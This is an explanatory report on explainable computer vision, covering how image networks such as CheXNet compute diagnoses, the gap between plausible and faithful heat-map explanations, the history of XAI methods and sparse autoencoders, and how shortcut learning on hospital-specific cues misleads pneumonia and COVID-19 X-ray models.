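# Explainable computer vision and the case for transparency in sensitive decisions

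## The black-box problem in decisions made from images

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests ways of making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Explainable computer vision is the part of XAI that deals with models that take images or video as input. It is needed because modern image recognition runs mostly on neural networks. Researchers call these networks black-box models because people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other. The concern is greatest when a model advises on a sensitive decision, meaning one whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, safety or rights.

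Reading a chest X-ray can lead to a sensitive decision. Suppose a hospital runs a model on its chest films, and for one patient the screen shows "pneumonia, 0.87". A radiologist must accept or reject the finding. Accepting a false alarm can put the patient on the wrong treatment, and rejecting a correct finding can leave an infection untreated. This is called a human-supervised decision system, because a responsible person makes the decision using the model's output as advice.

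Looking at the film again will not always settle the matter. Pneumonia often appears only vaguely on an X-ray and can resemble other conditions, as Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) point out in *CheXNet*, which describes a real model much like the one in the example. They had four radiologists label the same 420 films, then scored each reader, human or machine, against the labels of the others. They used F1, which combines the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that were right with the share of pneumonia cases the reader found; a perfect score is 1. The radiologists scored between 0.356 and 0.442, averaging 0.387, and the model scored 0.435. Neither the radiologists nor the model had the patient's history or a side view, which a working radiologist might have. Even so, the radiologist in the example has their own uncertain reading and the output of a model that is competent but often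 wrong.

### From pixels to a score

CheXNet is a convolutional neural network with 121 layers. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues explain to radiologists how such a network works in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018). A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel, usually from 0 to 255. CheXNet first shrinks every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total.

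The network then slides a kernel, a small grid of numbers that is typically three by three, across the image. At each position the network multiplies every number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the nine products. For example, a kernel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540 where the brightness rises from 20 on the left through 110 to 200 on the right, and zero on an evenly grey patch. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, in this case a map of vertical edges.

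Two operations usually follow. An activation function, most often f(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative values with zero. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the map's height and width. The next layer applies its own kernels to these maps instead of the pixels, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those combinations.

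At the end a classifier turns the final features into an answer. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the whole process as ŷ = g(f(x)), where x is the image, f extracts the features and g classifies them. In a network like CheXNet, g is short. It averages each final feature map to a single number z, multiplies each z by a weight w, and adds the products to a constant b:

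s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts the total s to a number between 0 and 1. A total of about 1.9 becomes 0.87.

Training sets the kernels and weights automatically. It starts from provisional values, runs labelled images through the network and measures the error with a loss function L. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − α ∂L/∂w, where α sets the size of the step. CheXNet learned from 98,637 films, with labels from software that extracted diagnoses from radiology reports. It therefore learned to reproduce the software's findings, which may differ from the patient's actual condition.

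The score of 0.87 also does not necessarily mean that 87 of 100 such patients have pneumonia. Few films in collections of this kind show pneumonia, so CheXNet's loss function gives extra weight to errors on those that do. If one training film in a hundred shows pneumonia, a network that fits this loss perfectly turns a true probability p into a score q such that q/(1 − q) = 99 × p/(1 − p). A score of 0.87 then corresponds to a true probability of about 6 per cent. Developers can rescale scores against known outcomes, but the radiologist cannot tell from the number on the screen whether anyone has done so.

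### Why the weights give no reason

A hospital with access to the model could print out every kernel and every intermediate value for the patient's film. It could also break the last step into parts and tell the radiologist that feature 212 added 0.4 to the total and feature 655 took away 0.1. But feature 212 has no name. It is computed through more than a hundred layers of arithmetic, and training kept it because it reduced the loss, whether or not it matches anything a radiologist would recognize. It may respond to a hazy patch in the lower lung, to something that often accompanies hazy patches, or to a mixture of the two.

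Scale makes this worse because convolutional networks have millions of learned parameters. A change in an early kernel alters everything downstream, so a single weight means little apart from the rest. Yamashita and colleagues write that deep learning "does not leave an audit trail to explain its decisions". A short decision tree does leave one, since a doctor can read its rules in order and object to any of them. The rules might check whether the X-ray shows an opacity and whether the patient has a fever.

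This difficulty remains in the models developed since CheXNet. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (Sruthy and Navamani, 2026) reviews 76 studies published from 2023 onwards. Researchers now use convolutional networks alongside vision transformers, a newer kind of network, and hybrids of the two. Some systems combine the X-ray with laboratory values, clinical records or recordings of the patient's breathing. These systems also compute their answers through large numbers of learned weights, and the added inputs give a doctor more possible influences on each answer to consider.

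### What counts as an explanation

Researchers respond to the black-box problem in two broad ways. One is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained model as it is and uses a separate procedure to explain its answer. The other is to build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow the steps it uses to compute its prediction. For example, an interpretable pneumonia model might first score findings that radiologists have names for, then calculate the diagnosis from those scores alone.

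The most familiar post-hoc explanation for images is the heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image a method scores as important to the prediction. CheXNet produces one along with its score. Suppose the map for the patient in the example highlights a hazy area at the base of the right lung. The radiologist would probably find this explanation plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. Plausibility is different from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. The map is faithful only if the score of 0.87 depended on that area.

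An experiment on malaria shows why an explanation's faithfulness to the model should be distinguished from its plausibility to people. In *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction*, Meske and Bunde (2020) trained two networks on 27,558 images of single blood cells, half of them carrying the parasite. They then applied LIME, a post-hoc method that switches patches of an image on and off and fits a simple model to the changes in the score. For both networks, LIME often marked the black border around the cell as relevant, although the border has no bearing on malaria. Either the explanations were faithful and the networks had a fault, or the explanations were unfaithful and the fault lay with LIME. The highlighted images alone are not enough to determine which, but an implausible explanation may be more informative than a plausible one.

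The field's vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected three incompatible ways of separating "explainability" from "interpretability" and added a fourth. In theirs, explainability means giving a particular audience insights that meet a need, and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. Other authors use "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretability" for models that people can read directly. Writers on computer vision mostly don't distinguish the two. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, found them calling the same output an explanation in one place and an interpretation in another, for no obvious reason. Wan and colleagues treat the two words as equivalent, as does this report, which uses "post-hoc" and "interpretable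 by design" where the difference between the approaches matters.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

At least four parties have a stake in the X-ray model, and they face different decisions, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to another.

The developer wants to find faults and can still change the model, so an explanation for this purpose can be technical and draw on thousands of images at once. Rajaraman, Candemir and colleagues (2018), in *Visualization and Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Detecting Pneumonia*, list tuning the network and understanding its failures among the uses of explanation. Saeed and Omlin add that knowing which features each model uses might help in choosing between models that perform about equally well. The black borders in the malaria images are typical of what a developer would investigate. Accuracy figures would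 not have drawn attention to them, and further tests could establish whether the networks really used them.

The supervisor in the example is a radiologist with one film and little time. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from the hospitals of one university. Most said they wanted a model to be explainable so that they could trust it and use it with confidence. Many also wanted to check the features behind its output, or to express a degree of certainty in their reports. When they explain their own diagnoses to colleagues, 44 of the 46 point to important features in the image, which suggests they would find the same kind of explanation natural from a model. About half had no significant experience with machine learning. The survey is good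 evidence of what radiologists ask for, but much weaker evidence of what would help them.

Trust is also an awkward aim for this audience. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a finding needs an explanation that looks different when the 0.87 is wrong. An explanation that raised confidence equally in every case would not help with that decision.

Patients seldom see the model. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a chain of trust in which physicians must judge whether to trust the model's output, and patients must judge whether to trust their physicians' reliance on it. A patient who wants to contest the result needs a reason specific enough to dispute. A second doctor could check the claim that the model treated an old scar as a fresh infection, but not a bare score of 0.87. The same holds outside medicine. Saeed and Omlin describe a loan applicant who asks why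 they were refused, to check whether the decision complied with the law.

The regulator decides whether hospitals may use the system at all, before this patient has arrived, so a heat map for one film is of little help. Wan and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction and which clinicians typically need, from global ones, which describe a model's decision logic as a whole and may be needed in safety-critical uses. A regulator needs something closer to a global explanation, one that shows what the model relies on across all the patients, scanners and hospitals it will be used with.

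### The argument for transparency before use

Papers on explainable computer vision usually justify the work in their opening paragraphs, and the justification has changed little in eight years. In an early example, *Understanding the learned behavior of customized convolutional neural networks* (2018), Rajaraman, Silamut and colleagues built classifiers for blood cells photographed by a smartphone attached to a microscope, to help screen for malaria in places short of trained staff. They called the networks' lack of transparency "a serious drawback" in medicine, because "poorly understood model behavior could adversely impact subsequent clinical decision-making". In *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), Khadidos, Nanyonga and colleagues write that "physicians and regulators demand transparency to ensure algorithmic reliability, safety,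 and accountability". *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), a study with 33 physicians, calls transparency through explainable AI "critical" for bringing such systems into high-risk clinical settings.

These introductions often conflate the claim that doctors do not use opaque models with the claim that they should not. Opacity is only one possible reason for low adoption. Sruthy and Navamani attribute the limited clinical use of image-only pneumonia models to causes including biased datasets, scarce testing at outside hospitals, and poor transfer from one setting to another. The claim that doctors should not use opaque models is the one that matters for policy, and it would need an argument even if every hospital already used one.

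Papers in the field rarely set that argument out step by step. The five premises below are a reconstruction of what their introductions usually assert or assume.

1. **Test accuracy does not show what a model relies on.** *AI in Medical Imaging Informatics* makes the point directly: highly accurate networks are still black boxes, so it is essential to verify that their predictions come from appropriate features and not from overfitting, that is, from quirks of the training data.
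2. **An explanation can show faithfully what the model relies on.** Khadidos and colleagues say that heat maps and LIME help clinicians verify whether a network's focus matches meaningful patterns in the lung. Their own two networks reached accuracies of 84.6 and 79.7 per cent, and they took the highlighted lung regions as support for the reliability of the predictions.
3. **A supervisor who sees the explanation decides better.** The malaria paper states the negative form of this, that poor understanding of a model could harm the clinical decision.
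4. **The people whom a decision affects have a claim to reasons for it.** Technical papers tend to touch on this only in passing, as a matter of accountability. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey of the field, asks who is responsible if things go wrong.
5. **No other assurance does the same job.** Authors seldom say this outright, but words such as "critical" and "imperative" depend on it.

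The conclusion is that a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect should not advise a responsible person on a sensitive decision.

Premise 3 depends on premise 2, because if heat maps were plausible but not faithful, a radiologist who consulted them might become more confident without becoming more accurate. Premise 4 does not depend on premise 3, since a patient could have a claim to reasons even if giving them did not improve any diagnosis. It does require explanations to be faithful, because a reason that played no part in the result does not explain it.

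Premise 5 turns a case for explanation into a case against using models that lack it. Without it, the other premises could all be true and a hospital could still justify using such a model by citing a different safeguard, such as extensive testing. Saeed and Omlin themselves report two situations in which the literature regards explanation as unnecessary. The first is when a bad result has no severe consequences, which is why the argument covers only sensitive decisions. The second is when people have studied the problem in depth and tested the system well in practice, as with machines that sort mail by postal code. Anyone who holds premise 5 must explain why similar study and testing could not justify using a chest X-ray model.

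## How explainable computer vision relates to explainable AI as a whole

Explainable computer vision is the part of explainable AI that deals with models that take images as input. Some of its methods began outside vision, while others began with image networks and later spread to language models. The early papers on image networks had little to do with medicine or policing.

### Gradient maps and general methods

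AI researchers studied explanation long before neural networks could recognize photographs. Expert systems reasoned with rules that people had written, so they could show users the rules behind their advice. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) traces explainable AI back to that work. Neural networks have no such rules to show, but *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens et al., 2009) proposed a kind of explanation that doesn't need them. For a classifier that gives a case x the probability p(x), the explanation is the gradient of p at x, which lists how quickly the probability would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. This definition fits many kinds of classifier, whatever data they take.

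Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied a similar idea to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and acknowledged the earlier work. Their network was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the inputs were pixels, they could display the gradient as a picture with one value per pixel, an early form of the heat map. They also generated images that maximized the score for a class, to show what the network associated with that class.

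Their numerical test measured how well the maps locate objects. They turned the maps into outlines and entered a competition in which programs draw boxes around the objects in photographs. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but it had been trained for the task, while their network had been trained without any boxes. The gradient evidently carries information about where an object is. They did not test whether the maps help anyone understand or supervise a network.

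In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus showed which inputs excite the feature maps in each layer, and covered parts of an image to find which ones mattered to the result. They complained that without knowing how and why networks work, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". They were writing for people who build networks, and did not give the need for transparency in sensitive decisions as their reason.

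Researchers began applying general methods to images a few years later. LIME, the method in the malaria experiment, dates from 2016. SHAP followed in 2017 and divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Akhtar classes both as model-agnostic because they only need to query a model, without access to its internal workings. The same software can therefore explain a loan model or an X-ray model. Meanwhile, vision researchers developed their own methods, above all Grad-CAM (2017), which produces heat maps from the inner layers of most convolutional networks without changing the networks.

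From 2016 onwards, language researchers also occasionally borrowed heat-map methods from computer vision to score words instead of pixels, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe in *Mechanistic?* (2024).

### The DARPA programme

A research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to spread the name XAI. DARPA presented the programme to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme manager, Gunning (2016), described its target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations. This user should be able to tell why the system gave one answer and not another, when it succeeds or fails, and when to trust it.

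Gunning set two kinds of problem, so image recognition was central to the programme but only part of it. In the first, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on simulated missions and decides which tasks to give them next. In the second, an analyst searches huge collections of images, video and other data, and a model recommends items of interest. The analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms, much as the radiologist does with the score of 0.87.

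Gunning's evaluation plan went well beyond the tests of 2013. He proposed to measure whether users were satisfied with an explanation, could predict what the system would do, made better decisions, and trusted the system appropriately. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Several teams worked on image tasks, such as detecting pedestrians or answering questions about photographs.

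The programme also stated the argument for transparency early and prominently. DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls explainable AI essential "if future warfighters are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. Calling it essential assumes the argument's fifth premise, that no other assurance would do the same job. By November 2017 Gunning had widened the list of users in a programme update of the same title, which lists transport, medicine, finance and law alongside security and the military.

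A 2016 slide by Gunning plots prediction accuracy against explainability for the learning techniques of the day, as a trade-off that new research should improve. He labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the chart illustrates an assumption rather than measurements, and it probably had a longer influence than it deserved. Akhtar, writing in 2023, found it hard to identify any study that rigorously established the trade-off. Researchers widely presumed it anyway, which Akhtar gives as a reason why they put more work into post-hoc tools than into models that are interpretable by design.

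### What images change

Suppose a bank refuses a loan using a model that received a row of data about the applicant: an income of 28,000, debts at 45 per cent of income, two missed payments and six years in the same job. SHAP might show that the debts lowered the applicant's score by 0.30, the missed payments lowered it by 0.15 and the steady job raised it by 0.10. Each number belongs to a feature that somebody named before training, so the applicant can reply that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake.

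The X-ray model received 50,176 pixels. Suppose the pixel in row 150, column 70 has a brightness of 131, and SHAP attributes a 0.0002 increase in the pneumonia score to it. Nobody can use that value, because the same brightness could come from infected lung, a rib or the edge of the heart. If the patient had stood slightly to the left, the same position would show something else, but the diagnosis would not change. A pixel position therefore has no fixed meaning across images, unlike a column in a loan file, which means the same thing for every applicant.

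An explanation of an image model has to supply meaningful units, which the loan file already had. Wan and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this, localization and semantics. Localization divides the image into regions and marks the ones that mattered to the prediction. Semantics breaks the prediction down into concepts that people have words for.

Neither answer alone gives the radiologist enough information. A heat map over the base of the right lung does not show whether the score rose because of haze, a rib edge or a tube. In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) make the same point with birds, where a heat map does not separate "bird beak" from "bright area". The output "opacity, 0.8" does not show whether the opacity is the patch the radiologist is worried about, or whether the model's "opacity" matches theirs. Wan and colleagues note that recent studies try to give both answers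 together.

"What if" explanations are also more complicated for images. The bank can tell the applicant that debts at 35 per cent of income would have been low enough. The equivalent for the X-ray is a second image, identical except that the haze is gone. Someone has to make that image, often with a generative model, and the radiologist then has to trust that the generative model removed only the haze.

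*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) mentions that interpretability can take a more direct approach in vision because the data are visual, and Akhtar credits the same convenience with much of the research activity in the area. But the ease of looking at an explanation also makes a weak one persuasive. A radiologist has usually formed some view of the film before the heat map appears. If the map marks haze they have already noticed, they see the agreement at once, which makes the map plausible but is not evidence that it is faithful.

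A loan officer can also be misled, since "high debts" is a plausible reason for a refusal. But the officer cannot see in the file that the debts lowered the score by 0.30, so is probably more aware of relying on the software for that claim. Nguyen and colleagues list faithfulness first among the field's challenges, and warn that people may read too much into the blurred regions of a heat map.

### Classifying methods and classifying needs

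In their survey, Wan and colleagues sort explainable computer vision methods along four dimensions. Intent is whether the explanation is post-hoc or the model is interpretable by design. Object is what the explanation covers: a single image, a group such as a category or concept, or the whole model. Presentation is the form in which people receive the explanation. Methodology is how the method arrives at the explanation, for which they use three levels from Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation": association (finding what goes together), intervention (changing something and watching the effect) and counterfactual (asking what would have happened otherwise). The following table classifies five methods, each of which may have several labels in one column.

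| Method and what it contributes | Intent | Object | Presentation | Methodology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM: marks regions important to a score | post-hoc | one image | heat map | association |
| CaCE: estimates how much the presence of a concept changes the output | post-hoc | a category | number | counterfactual |
| Network Dissection: scores how well a network's units match named concepts | post-hoc | whole model | number | intervention |
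| ProtoPNet: compares parts of an image with learned examples | by design | image patches, concepts | examples, similarity scores | association |
| Concept bottleneck model: predicts named concepts, then the answer | by design | concepts, categories | concepts | intervention |

Intent and object carry over to the loan model unchanged. A bank can explain a model after training or choose a readable one, and it can explain one refusal or its whole lending policy. Wan and colleagues find both distinctions throughout the general XAI literature. Methodology also carries over, but its categories are the least clear of the four. Network Dissection is classed as "intervention", although it measures a network without altering it. Covering part of an image and watching the score is an intervention in the ordinary sense, yet methods that perturb the input are classed as "counterfactual".

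Wan and colleagues consider presentation the dimension most distinctive of vision. Even presentation is only partly distinctive, because numbers, decision trees and examples can also explain a loan decision. Only heat maps, outlined regions and generated images need a picture.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Nguyen and colleagues use four families: heat maps, concept bottleneck models, prototype methods (which compare an image with learned examples) and hybrids of these. This grouping is easier to remember and follows what the user sees. Akhtar first separates post-hoc methods from models with built-in explanations, then divides the post-hoc methods by the information they need from the model. The second division matters to a hospital that buys a product without access to the network's interior, because the hospital can then use only model-agnostic methods. Akhtar describes these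 as computationally demanding and dependent on heuristics that can have unintended effects on the explanation.

Explainable computer vision has developed a literature of its own. Wan and colleagues list 27 surveys from 2020 to 2025. Eleven cover XAI in general, and the other sixteen cover areas closer to vision, such as image segmentation, models that combine images with text, or a particular type of network.

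All of these schemes describe what methods do. Sheh and Monteath start instead from what an application demands, and they describe an explanation by its source, depth and scope:

- Source is where the information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, in a form that still has meaning for people. A post-hoc rationalization comes from outside that process.
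- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers the inputs of the present case. A model explanation also covers how training produced the model.
- Scope is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches the user how the system behaves more generally.

A heat map is a shallow explanation because it identifies the attributes that mattered without explaining how the model used them. That is enough for some applications. If a service robot takes a strange route, its owner may be content with any plausible account that fits the behaviour. Forensic and compliance work needs an introspective explanation, drawn from the model's actual decision process, with enough depth to show how the model used the attributes.

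Suppose the pneumonia finding was a false alarm and the treatment harmed the patient. An investigator would want to know that software had extracted CheXNet's training labels from written reports, and whether those labels were often wrong for films like this one. No heat map contains that information. Sheh and Monteath's scheme makes this gap visible, while the scheme of Wan and colleagues can classify the map under all four headings without revealing it.

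One difficulty with their scheme is that it depends heavily on what counts as meaningful, since they concede that a printout of every weight and activation is trivially introspective but useless to people. The paper also dates from 2018, so its complaint that researchers have largely forgotten model explanations and teaching explanations describes the literature of that time.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

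A heat map relates a network's output to its input but doesn't show the computation in between. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) aims to explain that computation and makes three claims: neural networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect those features, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that join them.

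Their best-known example is a set of neurons in InceptionV1, a network for classifying images. According to *Curve Detectors*, each of these neurons responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and gradually less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Brightness, texture and colour make no difference. Together they cover every orientation, and they fire at only about 10 per cent of positions in an image. The network was trained only to classify images, so the curve detectors were a surprise.

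Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, and rebuilt the procedure as an artificial network that people can read (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). This is much stronger evidence than a heat map that looks right, because other researchers can run the rebuilt version and compare it with the original. But it explains much less, because a curve is a small part of an object, and most of the path from curves to a label such as "pneumonia" would still be unexplained.

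This work started mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that when Olah first used the term in 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant heat maps. The approach was new to computer vision, but the researchers behind it moved on to language models, where they met a mixed reception. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts how established language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering methods that the field had already adopted and refined.

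Language models then became the proving ground for a tool that has since come back to vision. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like feature 212 in the X-ray model, which might mix haze with something that merely accompanies it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes the list of activations h from one layer of the original network and approximates it as a weighted sum of learned directions:

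h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d stands for a candidate feature, and its nonnegative weight a is the strength of that feature in the image. There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training minimizes the approximation error plus, in a common version, a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. This penalty drives most of the weights to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 2, so h = (2, 2), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild h from the first two directions with weights of 2 and 2, which sum to 4, or from the third alone with a weight of about 2.8. The penalty is lower for the single direction, so the autoencoder represents h as one feature spread over two neurons. A weakness of this approach is that both descriptions fit the activations equally well, so the choice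 between them depends on the penalty.

Sparse autoencoders were applied to language models in October 2023, to the early layers of InceptionV1 in September 2024, and to large vision models by February 2025, according to the bibliography of *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025). In InceptionV1, researchers looked for more curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. In 2025 Pach, Karthik and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders learn "monosemantic" features, which each respond to one kind of content, in models that combine vision and language.

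*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates how short the resulting descriptions can be. The experiments paired three image networks with language models. On average, about five features were active per image for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, compared with about eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2, which were both trained on images without labels. A radiologist could read a list of five items, but a short list can still be wrong because a feature has the wrong name or did not affect the answer.

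Researchers therefore need several kinds of test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have labelled. If a feature called "striped" is active on the images labelled as striped and inactive on the others, the name is probably right. This does not show that the network uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues did in 2025 when they steered CLIP with sparse autoencoders.

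Vision transformers, the newer kind of network, also make it harder to locate the cause of a feature's activity. They mix information from across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the patch that caused it. A researcher who has named a feature therefore still has to find which part of the image activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) examines such causes.

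### Is it a subfield?

Explainable computer vision is a subfield of explainable AI in subject matter, but it did not simply descend from the wider field, because methods have moved in both directions. Gradient methods came to image networks from work on classifiers in general, while heat maps spread from vision to language. Mechanistic interpretability began with image networks, and sparse autoencoders later came to vision from work on language models. The two literatures overlap and share a vocabulary, but explainable computer vision has a special problem with its inputs.

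The distinction matters when someone applies evidence from one literature to the other. SHAP values for a loan refer to the columns in the applicant's file. For an X-ray, they depend on how someone divided the image into patches, and a different division can give a different explanation of the same score. Proof that loan officers understand SHAP values would therefore be weak evidence that radiologists understand heat maps. Findings about how people weigh a machine's advice may transfer better, since loan officers and radiologists both have to decide whether to accept a recommendation that could be wrong.

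## How a vision model can be right for the wrong reasons

The argument for transparency starts from the premise that test accuracy does not show what a model relies on. The main evidence comes from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no valid connection with what the model is supposed to recognize. A model that uses a shortcut can score well on thousands of test images and then fail on images from another hospital.

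Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. Counting his correct answers would not have revealed this as long as the questioner stayed in view.

### How training rewards a shortcut

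Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 300 of its X-rays show a particular disease, compared with 20 at Hospital B. Technicians at Hospital A also place a small metal marker in the corner of every X-ray. The marker has nothing to do with the disease, but the disease is 15 times as common on X-rays with the marker.

Consider the simplest model that could use the marker. It computes s = b + wm, where m is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it is not, and the sigmoid function turns s into a probability q. At the start w is 0, and b is set so that q is 0.16 for every film, the overall share with the disease. A common loss function charges each film −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With y as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (q − y)m. Only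 Hospital A's films contribute to it:

∂L/∂w = (1,000 × 0.16 − 300) / 2,000 = −0.07

The gradient is negative, so training raises w. Training then keeps adjusting w and b until q is 0.30 for films with the marker and 0.02 for films without it. This lowers the average loss from 0.44 to 0.35, although the model has learned nothing about lungs.

A real network can learn the visual features of infected lungs, which also reduce the loss. But the loss function does not distinguish valid features from invalid ones, and a sharp-edged marker that always sits in the same corner may be easier to learn than a vague haze that can appear anywhere in the lung.

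The usual measure of success in these studies is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Turning a model's scores into decisions requires a threshold, and lowering it catches more disease but causes more false alarms. For every possible threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of diseased films caught against the share of healthy films wrongly flagged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased film scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

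The pooled films include 320 diseased and 1,680 healthy ones, which make 537,600 pairs. In 294,000 pairs, the diseased film comes from Hospital A and the healthy one from Hospital B, so the marker model ranks them correctly. In 14,000 pairs, the reverse is true and it ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 229,600 pairs, both films come from the same hospital and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.76. Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.50.

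Developers normally test a model on films they kept out of training. If they set aside a random fifth, the test set will contain about 60 diseased films out of 200 from Hospital A and 4 out of 200 from Hospital B. The marker predicts disease in this set as well as it did in training, and the AUC is again about 0.76. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), researchers often overlook poor generalization because the test images usually come from the same population as the training images.

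Scoring the model separately on each hospital's films would expose this shortcut. But someone has to think of dividing the films by hospital, out of many possible groupings such as scanner, ward or age.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a close real counterpart in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They retrained the CheXNet design on films from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used films from a third, in Indiana, as an external test. The three sets totalled 158,323 films. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2 per cent of the NIH films and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana films.

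The network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films when the same test set was split by hospital. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. On films from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815, with a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia.

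These figures suggest that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, but Indiana could have differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
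| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the balanced one has the worst result on familiar hospitals and the best in Indiana. A developer choosing by internal test scores would have picked the first network, which has the worst result in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original drop, because the researchers created the shortcut themselves and could watch its effect grow.

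Metal markers helped to identify the hospital, but removing them would probably not have solved the problem, because a separate network could often manage without them. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Another network sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai films into inpatient and emergency films without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its films with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

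Two networks trained on a single system did about as well in Indiana as on data from the system they were trained on, so the study does not show that every network fails elsewhere. However, there were too few Indiana cases to rule out a moderate drop.

Many early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of this problem. They learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The model did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. A second model, trained on X-rays from one region of Spain,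 also did badly on images from elsewhere. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found that models were accurate on sources seen in training and did poorly on others.

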